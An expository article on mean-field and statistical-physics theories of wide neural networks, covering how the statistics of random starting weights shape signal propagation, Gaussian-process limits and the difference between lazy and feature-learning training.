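# Mean-field and statistical-mechanics models of training wide neural networks, and which statistics of the starting weights determine what is learned

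## Random starting weights and the idea of a macroscopic description

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function fits a set of examples. Practitioners usually draw the starting weights at random, so two people who train the same network on the same examples start and finish with different weights. Yet if the network is large enough, the two trained functions can be nearly the same. Researchers use mean-field and statistical-mechanics models to try to explain why, and to predict the common result. As in the physics of gases and magnets, they look for averages over many weights that obey their own equations, rather than following individual weights. Such a description keeps only some features of the random starting weights, and which ones it keeps depends on the network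 and how it is trained.

### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest case has a single layer of N intermediate units, the hidden neurons, between input and output:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Neuron i multiplies these numbers by its own list of incoming weights wᵢ and adds up the results to get its pre-activation, wᵢ·x. It then applies a fixed activation function φ. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight aᵢ and averages over all N neurons, where N is called the width. A network with 10 inputs and 10,000 neurons has 110,000 weights.

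The starting law is the probability distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. In the textbook case, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero, so one or two variances specify the law. One could also set each weight to +1 or −1 by a coin flip, or draw a neuron's weights so that they depend on each other.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is here half the squared difference between the output f(x) and the correct answer y, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow, and for this network the equations are short. If the unit of time absorbs the factor 1/N, they read

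daᵢ/dt = ⟨(y − f(x)) φ(wᵢ·x)⟩ and dwᵢ/dt = ⟨(y − f(x)) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the examples and φ′ is the slope of φ. The learned function is whatever f has become when training stops. It is a better object of study than the final weights, since renumbering the neurons changes the list of weights and leaves f untouched.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and every gradient, and that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of so many coupled, nonlinear equations. But the neurons are coupled only through f(x), which is an average over all of them. The motion of neuron i depends on its own weights and on that average. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, exploits this structure. *The Many Faces of Mean Field Theory* (Praturu, 2026) explains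 that the method replaces the variables that interact with a given variable by their averages, then requires the calculated averages to match the assumed ones.

### Why averages are predictable

Before training, the N terms in the sum are independent random numbers with the same distribution. If each term has standard deviation s, their average has standard deviation s/√N. For ReLU neurons with all weights drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and an input of length 1, the contribution of a single neuron, aᵢφ(wᵢ·x), has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The standard deviation of the average is about 0.07 for 100 neurons and 0.007 for 10,000 neurons, which is 1 per cent of the value for a single neuron.

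In this example the outputs cluster around zero because positive and negative outgoing weights cancel. Other averages have more informative limits. For example, the average of φ(wᵢ·x)² over the neurons, which measures how strongly the layer responds to the input, tends to 0.5. With 10,000 neurons, it typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.01.

The argument needs a finite variance. If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with very heavy tails, a few very large weights can dominate the sum however many neurons there are, and the outputs of wide networks may then converge to stable processes instead of Gaussian ones. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews this line of work. For distributions with lighter tails, the square-root rate holds quite generally. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García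 and Trevisan (2026) prove error bounds of order one over the square root of the width for random networks of many architectures.

The argument also needs independence, which training ends at the first step because every neuron responds to the same error y − f(x). It still works when N is large because f(x) then hardly varies from one draw of the starting weights to the next, so the neurons move almost as if the error had been fixed in advance. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) worked this out for networks of the form above in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*. In their calculation, which is not a full proof, the spread between draws stays of order 1/√N for any finite training time and, under certain conditions, shrinks to order 1/N late in training.

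### Summary statistics, self-averaging and closed equations

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody computes their paths. Pressure and temperature are averages over the molecules, and the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates them without describing any individual molecule. Simon and colleagues use this law as the model case for the theory of wide networks because physicists derive it for infinitely many molecules, yet it is accurate for real, finite amounts of gas.

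A macroscopic description of a network relies on summary statistics, which physicists call order parameters. Each is an average that describes many individual weights together, as temperature describes the velocities of many molecules.

Self-averaging is the property that makes a summary statistic predictable. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, define a quantity as self-averaging if, for every positive ε, the probability that it differs from its mean by more than ε goes to zero as the system grows. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, give a counterexample in which a quantity's distribution has two separate peaks. Its mean may lie between the peaks, where almost no samples fall. A network's starting output is another counterexample if the factor 1/N in the formula for f is replaced by 1/√N. In the ReLU example, this output then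 varies by about 0.71 at every width. The starting function is therefore random even in the wide limit, the idealised case of infinite N, although the layer's average squared response is still self-averaging.

Equations are closed if the future of the summary statistics depends on nothing but the summary statistics. This is the demanding requirement, and a case simple enough to do by hand shows what it buys. Let φ(z) = z, so that the network is linear. Then f(x) = β·x, where β is the average of aᵢwᵢ over the neurons. Let A be the average of aᵢ², let W be the d-by-d matrix that averages wᵢwᵢᵀ (all products of two incoming weights of the same neuron), and write g = ⟨(y − f(x)) x⟩ for the correlation between the remaining error and the input. The gradient-flow equations then give

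dβ/dt = (W + A·I) g, dA/dt = 2β·g, dW/dt = βgᵀ + gβᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Since g depends only on β and the data, the right-hand sides contain no individual weights at all. With 10 inputs, 66 numbers do the work of 110,000.

The random starting weights affect training only through the initial values of β, A and W. If the weights are independent with mean zero, then as the network gets wider, β tends to zero, A to the variance of the outgoing weights, and W to the variance of the incoming weights times the identity matrix. Gaussian, coin-flip and uniform weights with the same two variances therefore lead to the same learned function in this limit. *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) proves a similar but much more general result for linear networks with several layers. Its proofs use only that the random entries are independent and identically distributed,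 with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

With ReLU or another nonlinear activation the same attempt runs into trouble. The output now obeys

df(x)/dt = ⟨K(x, x′)(y′ − f(x′))⟩,

where the average runs over training examples (x′, y′), and K(x, x′) is the average over neurons of φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′. A function of two inputs like K, which measures how similarly the network treats them, is a kernel, and this particular one is the tangent kernel: it determines how training on x′ changes the output on x. But K itself changes during training, its rate of change involves new and more complicated averages, and those in turn involve others. The list need not end. One way out is a setting in which the hidden features barely move, so that K stays constant and the chain stops there. Otherwise, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden note, the equations close only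 when one follows the whole distribution of the neurons' weights.

### The dictionary between physics and training

In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) tabulate the correspondences that physicists commonly draw between deep learning and statistical physics. Some of these are mathematical, while others are closer to metaphors.

The full list of weights corresponds to the microstate, the complete description of every particle in a gas. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat each neuron as a particle whose position is its own set of weights, so a network of N neurons is a gas of N particles. The analogy is exact in that swapping two neurons does not change f, just as swapping two identical molecules does not change a gas.

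The summary statistics correspond to the macrostate, but theorists have to find the right ones for a network, whereas the macroscopic variables of a gas are well known. The description is exact only if the statistics obey a closed set of equations, meaning that their current values are enough to determine how they change. Theorists have to establish this for each type of network. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) did so in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* for a network with few neurons and very many inputs. They proved that the true summary statistics stay close to the solution of a closed set of equations, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of inputs.

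Infinite width corresponds to the thermodynamic limit, the idealisation of infinitely many particles. The mathematics is the same, but real networks are much further from the limit. The factor 1/√N is 1 per cent for 10,000 neurons, against about three parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules. Mei and colleagues also need N to be much larger than the number of weights per neuron for their approximation to be good, which requires a very wide network when the input is an image. There is also more than one infinite-width limit. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, show that the powers of N multiplying the weights and the output determine whether the hidden features change at all during training.

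In neural network training, the data and the starting weights both correspond to frozen disorder, which physicists call quenched disorder. The standard physical example is a spin glass, a model magnet whose elementary magnets (spins) influence each other with random strengths that stay fixed while the spins fluctuate. The data match this well because the examples stay fixed while the weights change, but the match is less obvious for the starting weights, since training changes the weights. Pehlevan and Bordelon address this by writing the weights at any later time as the starting weights plus all the updates so far. The starting weights then appear in the equations as constant random coefficients, which makes the correspondence exact.

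Loss corresponds to energy, and for gradient flow the correspondence is also exact in a limited sense. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden define the energy of their particles as N times the loss, and training moves the particles downhill on that energy. They move more like beads sinking through honey, whose speed is proportional to the force, than like gas molecules, which conserve their energy. Huang and Deng add that the loss is not strictly a physical energy function, since it depends on the data and can change when the training procedure changes.

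Of these correspondences, the one between gradient noise and temperature is the loosest. In practice, each training step uses only a few randomly chosen examples (stochastic gradient descent), and this random choice makes the weights jitter somewhat as heat would. Huang and Deng stress that gradient noise, unlike thermal noise, is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the weights and the data, so it need not lead to the Gibbs distribution, the equilibrium distribution in physics. The correspondence becomes exact if one explicitly adds uniform Gaussian noise, as Mei and colleagues do in one version of their model.

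A larger mismatch is that noiseless training can preserve details of the starting weights that have no counterpart in a gas at equilibrium. A gas in a sealed box reaches the same pressure and temperature from any initial arrangement of its molecules, provided that the conserved quantities, such as the total energy, are the same. In contrast, when the linear model f(x) = β·x, with trainable weights β, is trained on a single example x₁, every update to β is a multiple of x₁, so the part of β at right angles to x₁ keeps its starting value. The loss still falls to zero, but the predictions on most other inputs depend on the random start. Networks with more weights than examples generally have many zero-loss solutions too, and the starting weights can determine which of them training reaches.

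Some physical systems do have this kind of memory. Below a critical temperature, a magnet settles into one of two opposite states and stays there, and spin glasses can have very many such states. These systems are probably a better analogy for trained networks than the gas is.

### Origins

The exchange between the two fields began with models of memory. In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a network that stores patterns as low-energy states, and Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, explains that its energy function is the same as that of a spin glass. In 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated the volume of weight space compatible with a given set of examples, which *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) treats as a much tighter application of physics to learning. Physicists also devised the teacher-student setting, in which a fixed network,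 the teacher, supplies the labels and a second network, the student, learns to imitate it. In the 1990s Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler derived closed equations for how the student's weights come to align with the teacher's, which Goldt and colleagues later made rigorous. Work on the wide limit began separately, in statistics. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. According to the history in *Beyond IID weights* (2023), this result was extended to deep networks only by Lee and colleagues in 2017 and Matthews and colleagues in 2018. Theories of training soon followed. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues described wide networks whose features stay fixed during training, while Mei and colleagues, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Chizat and Bach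 described ones whose features change.

### When two starting laws are equivalent

Suppose two networks have the same architecture, power of N in front of the sum, data, loss, learning rule and training time, but the starting weights of one are drawn from a law μ and those of the other from a law ν. The two laws are equivalent if, for every input x, the difference between the trained networks' outputs goes to zero in probability as N goes to infinity.

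Under this definition, a law is equivalent even to itself only when the learned function is self-averaging. Otherwise, it makes sense to compare the probability distributions of the learned functions.

Whether two distributions of starting weights are equivalent depends on what one holds fixed. Coin flips and Gaussian draws with equal variances are equivalent for the linear network above, but not necessarily for a ReLU network. Two distributions can also produce the same function before training without being equivalent. For example, halving every incoming weight and doubling every outgoing weight in a ReLU network leaves the function f unchanged. But in the tangent kernel, the term φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) shrinks to a quarter of its size and the term with aᵢ² grows fourfold, so the two networks generally compute different functions once training starts.

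Which laws are equivalent depends on how much of the law the closed equations retain. Sometimes they retain only a few numbers. In one experiment by Goldt and colleagues, the inputs have 784 components and the student and teacher have four neurons each. The student's 3,136 incoming weights matter only through the inner products of its weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's, which are a few dozen numbers at most. In other cases the equations retain a kernel. When the hidden features stay fixed, two laws that produce the same starting function and the same tangent kernel produce the same learned function.

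The macroscopic description is sometimes a whole density. In the theory of Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, the distribution of neurons obeys the same equation at finite and infinite width, and only the initial condition differs. At finite width, it is a random scatter of N points. At infinite width, it is the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Since that entire distribution enters as the initial condition, two starting distributions with the same variance but different shapes can lead to different learned functions.

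## Signals in an untrained network: why the variance of the weights is usually enough

Before training, two distributions of starting weights with the same variance usually produce deep networks with the same statistics, even if the networks later learn different functions. This is because each neuron after the first hidden layer sums signals from an entire layer, and the distribution of a sum of many independent random terms depends very little on the shape of the distribution of the individual terms.

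### From one layer to the next

Consider a network with several hidden layers, each of width N. If hⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j in one layer, the pre-activation of neuron i in the next layer is

h′ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ) + bᵢ, with j running from 1 to N.

The bias bᵢ is a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. The weights Wᵢⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases have mean zero and variance σ_b². Dividing the weight variance by N compensates for the number of terms in the sum, so the typical size of h′ᵢ does not depend on the width.

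Now hold the earlier layer fixed and average over the new weights and biases. Products of two different weights average to zero, so the variance of h′ᵢ is σ_w² times the layer's average of φ(hⱼ)², plus σ_b². That is true of every starting law with this variance. For large N the average over neurons is self-averaging, and its expected value can take its place. If the hⱼ are also Gaussian with variance q, then they behave like √q z, where z is a standard normal variable (mean zero, variance one), and

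q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

The assumption that the hⱼ are Gaussian comes from the central limit theorem, and it removes the dependence on every property of the weights except their variance. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, prove it for deep networks with a method that goes back to Lindeberg, in which they swap the weights for Gaussian ones with the same mean and variance and bound the error. For a single sum, one can swap the weights one at a time. If we expand a smooth function of the pre-activation in powers of the weight being swapped, the first-order term depends on that weight's mean and the second-order term on its variance, so on average neither changes. The first discrepancy is of third order. A typical weight has size 1/√N, so each swap adds an error of order N^(−3/2), and N swaps add up to an error of order 1/√N.

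If the weight distribution is symmetric, the third-order terms match too, and the error is smaller. For example, if 1,000 ReLU neurons feed a neuron through weights of equal size and random sign, the fourth moment of its pre-activation is about 2.988 times the squared variance, compared with 3 for an exact Gaussian.

In a deep network, all the neurons in a layer receive signals from the same earlier layer, so they are not independent at finite width. Hanin (2021) points out in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that Neal was wrong to call them independent in his thesis. But for a given input they depend on each other only through the earlier layer's average of φ(hⱼ)², and Hanin proves that this average stops fluctuating as the layers widen. The neurons then become independent Gaussian variables, and the same argument works for the next layer. Good error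 bounds are harder to get. A naive version of the swapping argument works only if each layer is much wider than the sixth power of the next layer's width. Giovagnini and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the averaging in the later layers.

### Fifty layers of ReLU

ReLU replaces the negative half of a symmetric distribution with zeros, so E[φ(√q z)²] = q/2. Without biases, the recursion becomes q′ = (σ_w²/2) q. At σ_w² = 2, the variance stays the same from layer to layer. At 1.8, each layer multiplies it by 0.9, and after 50 layers about 0.005 of the original variance remains. At 2.2, each layer multiplies it by 1.1, and after 50 layers it has grown about 117-fold.

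The shape of the distribution makes no difference to this calculation. Gaussian weights with variance 2/N, weights equal to √(2/N) or −√(2/N) with equal probability, and uniform weights between −√(6/N) and √(6/N) all have σ_w² = 2.

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), 30-layer ReLU networks converged when the starting scale took ReLU into account, and failed to converge with the earlier "Xavier" rule. The Xavier rule assumes linear activations, which for layers of equal width means σ_w² = 1. With ReLU, this setting halves the signal's variance at every layer and leaves about a billionth of it after 30 layers.

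### Order and chaos

A network can preserve the size of its signals and still lose the information in them, if different inputs end up with nearly the same pre-activations. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, therefore followed pairs of inputs. Let q₁ and q₂ be the variances for the two inputs in some layer, and c the correlation between their pre-activations. By the same averaging as before, the covariance in the next layer is

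q′₁₂ = σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b², with u₁ = √q₁ z₁ and u₂ = √q₂ (c z₁ + √(1−c²) z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Dividing by √(q′₁q′₂) gives the new correlation c′.

With tanh, an S-shaped activation bounded between −1 and 1, Poole and colleagues found that the variance typically settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers, while the correlation takes about 20. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the correlation map at that point,

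χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

χ is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between two signals. If χ is below 1, small differences shrink and all inputs converge, which is called the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, χ is above 1 and nearby inputs separate. The boundary at χ = 1 is often called the edge of chaos, and for tanh without biases it lies at σ_w² = 1. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely followed the predicted curves. Poole and colleagues saw the chaotic phase as partly an advantage, because the total curvature of a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, grows exponentially with depth there, so a random deep network can compute functions that no shallow network of reasonable size can match.

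ReLU only partly fits this picture. Its average squared slope is 1/2, so χ = 1 at σ_w² = 2, the same value that preserves the variance. But without biases, changing σ_w² rescales all the pre-activations together and doesn't affect correlations. At any σ_w², two perpendicular inputs reach a correlation of 0.32 after one step of the recursion and about 0.99 after 50. Some activations have no ideal setting. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) require both the overall size of a signal and small differences between signals to be stable. They classify the logistic sigmoid and softplus as activations that cannot meet both conditions.

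### Which depths could be trained

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the phase diagram to make a prediction about training. Near the fixed point c*, the correlation's distance from c* after l layers is proportional to exp(−l/ξ). The depth scale ξ equals −1/ln χ in the ordered phase, which is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 99 at χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the boundary between the phases. In the backward pass, the mean square of the gradients is multiplied by χ at every layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, which is false, but its predictions agreed well with measurements on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons.

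Schoenholz and colleagues then trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_w² between 1 and 4, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). The networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ. This limit was about the same for both datasets, different training times and two optimisers. They had no explanation for the factor of six.

Dropout, which switches off a random subset of the neurons at each training step, gave a sharper test of what limits trainable depth. Two copies of the same input pass through different subsets of neurons and drift apart, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ stays finite at every σ_w². The size of the gradients can still be stable. With only 1 per cent of the neurons dropped, the maximum trainable depth was about 100 layers, and the trainable region followed ξ. Stable gradients alone did not make deeper networks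 trainable, which suggests that correlations were the limiting factor. For ReLU networks, *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) gives the variance-preserving setting as σ_w² = 2/μ₂, where μ₂ is the mean square of the random factor that multiplies each neuron's output. If dropout removes half the neurons and doubles the output of the rest, μ₂ is 2 and the setting is 1, compared with 2 without dropout.

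*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation", and that no meaningful definition would tie it to correlation. The complaint about the phrase seems fair. Variances, correlations and gradient sizes are well defined, but the claim that a network can be trained if it preserves correlation is empirical, and the evidence for it comes mainly from plain networks like these.

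Plain networks are now rarely used. Most deep networks have normalisation layers and residual connections, and both change the recursion. The plain networks that Schoenholz and colleagues trained classified only 55 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although the aim was to study trainability rather than accuracy.

A normalisation layer rescales signals to a standard size. If it divides a layer's pre-activations by their standard deviation and there are no biases, then q returns to 1 at every layer and σ_w² cancels out of the forward pass. (It still affects training, because a gradient step turns large weights through a smaller angle than small ones.) A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, which gives gradients a direct path back. Residual connections alone do not control the variance. In a network of one-layer ReLU blocks with σ_w² = 2, each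 block doubles the variance, so 50 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵. But if each block normalises its input before applying ReLU and its weights, it adds 1 to the variance instead of doubling it, and a starting variance of 1 grows to 51 over 50 blocks. An error in σ_w² then changes the rate of linear growth instead of compounding. Roberts and Yaida redo the analysis of the critical point for residual networks.

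The starting variance still matters in networks without these additions, even shallow ones. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) trained tanh networks with two hidden layers and found that a large starting variance prevented learning. When the variance of a pre-activation exceeds 1/2, the distribution of tanh outputs splits into two peaks. At much larger variances, the peaks sit close to −1 and 1, where the slope of tanh, and hence the gradient, is nearly zero.

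### The Gaussian-process limit

In the wide limit, an untrained deep network is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel is the covariance of the last layer, as given by the recursions. This requires output weights of variance σ_w²/N, which corresponds to a factor of 1/√N in front of the final sum instead of 1/N.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, treat this process as a simple model of learning, in which conditioning on training examples gives predictions for new inputs. But the model leaves out feature learning, because its hidden representations do not depend on the labels.

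Neal considered non-Gaussian weights for one hidden layer. Hanin extended the result to deep networks with weights drawn from any distribution with mean zero and finite moments. Biases need separate treatment because each neuron has only one, so the shape of its distribution doesn't average out. If the output bias has a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, the output is non-Gaussian at every width. Hanin therefore assumes Gaussian biases, but initializing them to zero also works.

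Hanin's theorem does not specify how wide a network must be. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* gave the first general error bound for deep networks with non-Gaussian weights and any fixed set of inputs, but the bound shrinks very slowly as the width N grows. With two hidden layers it falls roughly as N^(−1/36), so halving it requires a network about 70 billion times as wide. In the paper, Balasubramanian and Ross presumed that the best possible rate was N^(−1/2).

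Two later papers reach that rate under extra conditions, which in both cases include Gaussian biases. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, allows ReLU and other activations of bounded slope but requires many finite moments, up to the 80th for a single input and three hidden layers. Giovagnini and colleagues require only three finite moments, but they also require a Gaussian first layer and a bounded activation with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

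These results describe the rate but give little guidance for a network of practical size. Celli's bound for a single input contains a factor of 7·2^(4L+16), where L is the number of hidden layers. At L = 3 this is about 1.9 billion, far too large for the factor 1/√N to offset at any realistic width. Celli also proves that the Gaussian limit still holds when the depth grows with the width, provided the depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ N, which is 2.7 at a width of one million. Simulations like those of Poole and colleagues are better evidence that the approximation is good at a width of 1,000.

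### When the variance is not enough

The central limit theorem needs many independent terms of finite variance, and a starting law can violate each part of this condition.

Weights with infinite variance are the most drastic case, because a few terms can dominate the sum. A standard family is the α-stable distributions with α below 2. The best known is the Cauchy distribution (α = 1), for which the average of N independent variables has the same distribution as one of them. *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer in which all the weights are α-stable. With a bounded activation, the sum over the N hidden units must be divided by N^(1/α) instead of √N to converge to a stable process. ReLU also passes on very large incoming weights, so the divisor becomes (N log N)^(1/α).

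In the ReLU limit, the network's function is a sum of separate functions, one for each component of the input, and each is made of two straight pieces with random slopes. This is because the neurons that dominate the output tend to have one incoming weight much larger than the others, so each responds to essentially one component. In the Gaussian limit, however, the components interact. Favaro and colleagues also prove that the tangent kernel stays random at infinite width in the ReLU case.

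Dependence between weights can have a similar effect even when every variance is finite. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* reviews work in which the limit can be a mixture of Gaussian processes if all the outgoing weights of a neuron share a random scale.

The first layer is a more ordinary exception. Its neurons sum over the d components of the input, and d stays fixed however wide the network becomes. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, the second-layer pre-activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.32 with Gaussian first-layer weights, but 0.5 with coin-flip weights of the same variance. The later layers apply the same recursion to these different starting values, so the limiting kernel depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights, as Hanin notes.

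The central limit theorem also applies to the first layer when the input has hundreds of components of similar size, such as the pixels of an image. But it may not apply if most of the components are zero, however many there are. An input with a single nonzero component, a common way to encode a word or a category, selects only one weight per neuron, so there is no sum over many weights.

Random orthogonal matrices are the subtlest exception. Such a matrix preserves the length of the activation vector and randomizes its direction. Each coordinate of a random direction in N dimensions is nearly Gaussian when N is large, so the variance recursion, the correlation recursion and the Gaussian-process limit are the same as for independent weights.

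The difference appears in the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches small changes of the input in different directions. The condition χ = 1 fixes only the mean of their squares, and *Neural networks* (2023) explains that the largest can still grow with depth. In a very wide linear network with 50 layers of Gaussian weights and σ_w² = 1, the squared singular values average 1, but the largest is about 137 and most are far below 1. With orthogonal weight matrices, they all equal 1.

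Pennington (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, computed the whole distribution of singular values for nonlinear networks. In experiments, networks learned orders of magnitude faster than others when all their singular values started close to 1, a property called dynamical isometry. According to *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), networks with S-shaped activations can have this property if their weights are orthogonal, but not if they are Gaussian. ReLU networks cannot get this property from orthogonal weights, because each layer sets about half of its outputs to zero and blocks changes in those directions. Networks whose initial weight distributions differ but give the same forward statistics can therefore train at very different speeds.

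The same idea works for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) finds that with ordinary random weights at the critical point, only patterns that are uniform across the image pass through many layers without fading. Starting weights designed for dynamical isometry allowed plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers to train without normalisation.

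## The starting scale of the output, and training with fixed hidden features

The final sum over a network's N hidden neurons can be multiplied by 1/√N or by 1/N. In a random network before training, this choice affects only the size of the output. When a very wide network is trained, the hidden neurons' weights stay almost exactly at their starting values if the factor is 1/√N, but move away from them if it is 1/N.

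### Small movements that add up

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, cover both cases with one adjustable number, γ. For a single hidden layer their network is

f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)), with hᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x.

All the starting weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance one, and the inputs here have length one. A larger γ shrinks the output and its gradients. The learning rate is γ², which compensates for this, so γ does not affect how fast the output initially responds to an error.

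Let eₘ = yₘ − f(xₘ) be the error on training example m, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. The derivative of f with respect to any weight contains the factor 1/(γ√N). Multiplying by the learning rate turns this into γ/√N, and gradient flow gives

daᵢ/dt = (γ/√N) Σₘ eₘ φ(hᵢ(xₘ)),

dhᵢ(x)/dt = (γ/√N) Σₘ eₘ aᵢ φ′(hᵢ(xₘ)) x·xₘ.

Everything after γ/√N is of order one, so a pre-activation moves at a rate of order γ/√N. The output collects the movements of all N neurons. Each neuron's contribution to f changes at a rate of order 1/(γ√N) times γ/√N, which is 1/N, and the N contributions add up to

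df(x)/dt = Σₘ K(x, xₘ) eₘ.

Here K is the tangent kernel from the first section. It is an average over neurons, so it is of order one at any width, and γ has cancelled out of it. The output therefore changes at a rate of order one even if each neuron barely moves.

This works because gradient descent pushes every neuron in the direction that reduces the same errors, so the N small changes add up instead of cancelling as the random starting terms do.

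### The richness parameter

If the labels are of order one, the output has to change by an amount of order one to fit them, which takes a time of order one. Over that time a pre-activation moves by an amount of order

γ₀ = γ/√N.

The richness parameter is γ₀ = γ/√N. If γ = 1, then γ₀ is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and zero in the wide limit. In this fixed-feature, or lazy, regime, the network can still fit its labels, but it uses the hidden features it had at the start. If γ instead grows as √N, then γ₀ stays constant, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/(γ₀N), and the hidden features change by a finite amount at any width. This is the feature-learning, or rich, regime, and it includes the networks with a factor of 1/N in the first section, which have γ₀ = 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the same holds in every layer of a deep network, where the part of a pre-activation that comes from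 training is proportional to γ₀.

(Notation varies. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) and *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) put 1/(γN) in front of the sum, so their γ is the γ₀ used here.)

The starting output has a typical size of 1/γ, or 1/(γ₀√N). With γ = 1 it is a random function of order one, whereas in the rich regime it vanishes as the network widens. In an intermediate choice, such as γ growing as the fourth root of N, both γ₀ and the starting output tend to zero.

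The tangent kernel changes even less than the pre-activations when γ₀ is small. To first order, the change in hᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, so the contributions of neurons with positive and negative outgoing weights cancel in the average. The remaining change is of order γ₀², or 1/N when γ = 1. Lee, Xiao and colleagues measured this in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), using ReLU networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers of weights fell as 1/√N. The kernel's change fell at a rate closer to 1/N, though the theory guarantees only 1/√N or faster.

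### Laziness without width

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" and argued that the effect comes from the scale of the output and has no special connection to neural networks or their width. A model with a single weight shows this. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), and suppose that w starts at 1, where the output is zero, and is trained until the output is 1. The final weight must satisfy w² = 1 + 1/α. If α = 100, w and the slope of f each change by only 0.5 per cent, so a straight line approximates f well throughout training. If α = 0.1, w must reach 3.3, and the slope more than triples.

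For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues' criterion is that training is lazy if the starting error times the curvature of the output, as a function of the weights, is much smaller than the square of the output's slope. In the example, the ratio of the first quantity to the second is 1/(2α), which is 0.005 for α = 100 and 5 for α = 0.1. Multiplying any smooth model by a large constant makes this ratio small if the starting output stays bounded. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer trains lazily in the wide limit if the neurons' contributions average to zero at the start and the factor in front of their sum shrinks more slowly than 1/N.

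In a ReLU network without biases, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger output factor. For example, doubling all the weights of a network with one hidden layer multiplies its output by four. Papers therefore often use "large initialisation" to mean lazy training and "small initialisation" to mean rich training.

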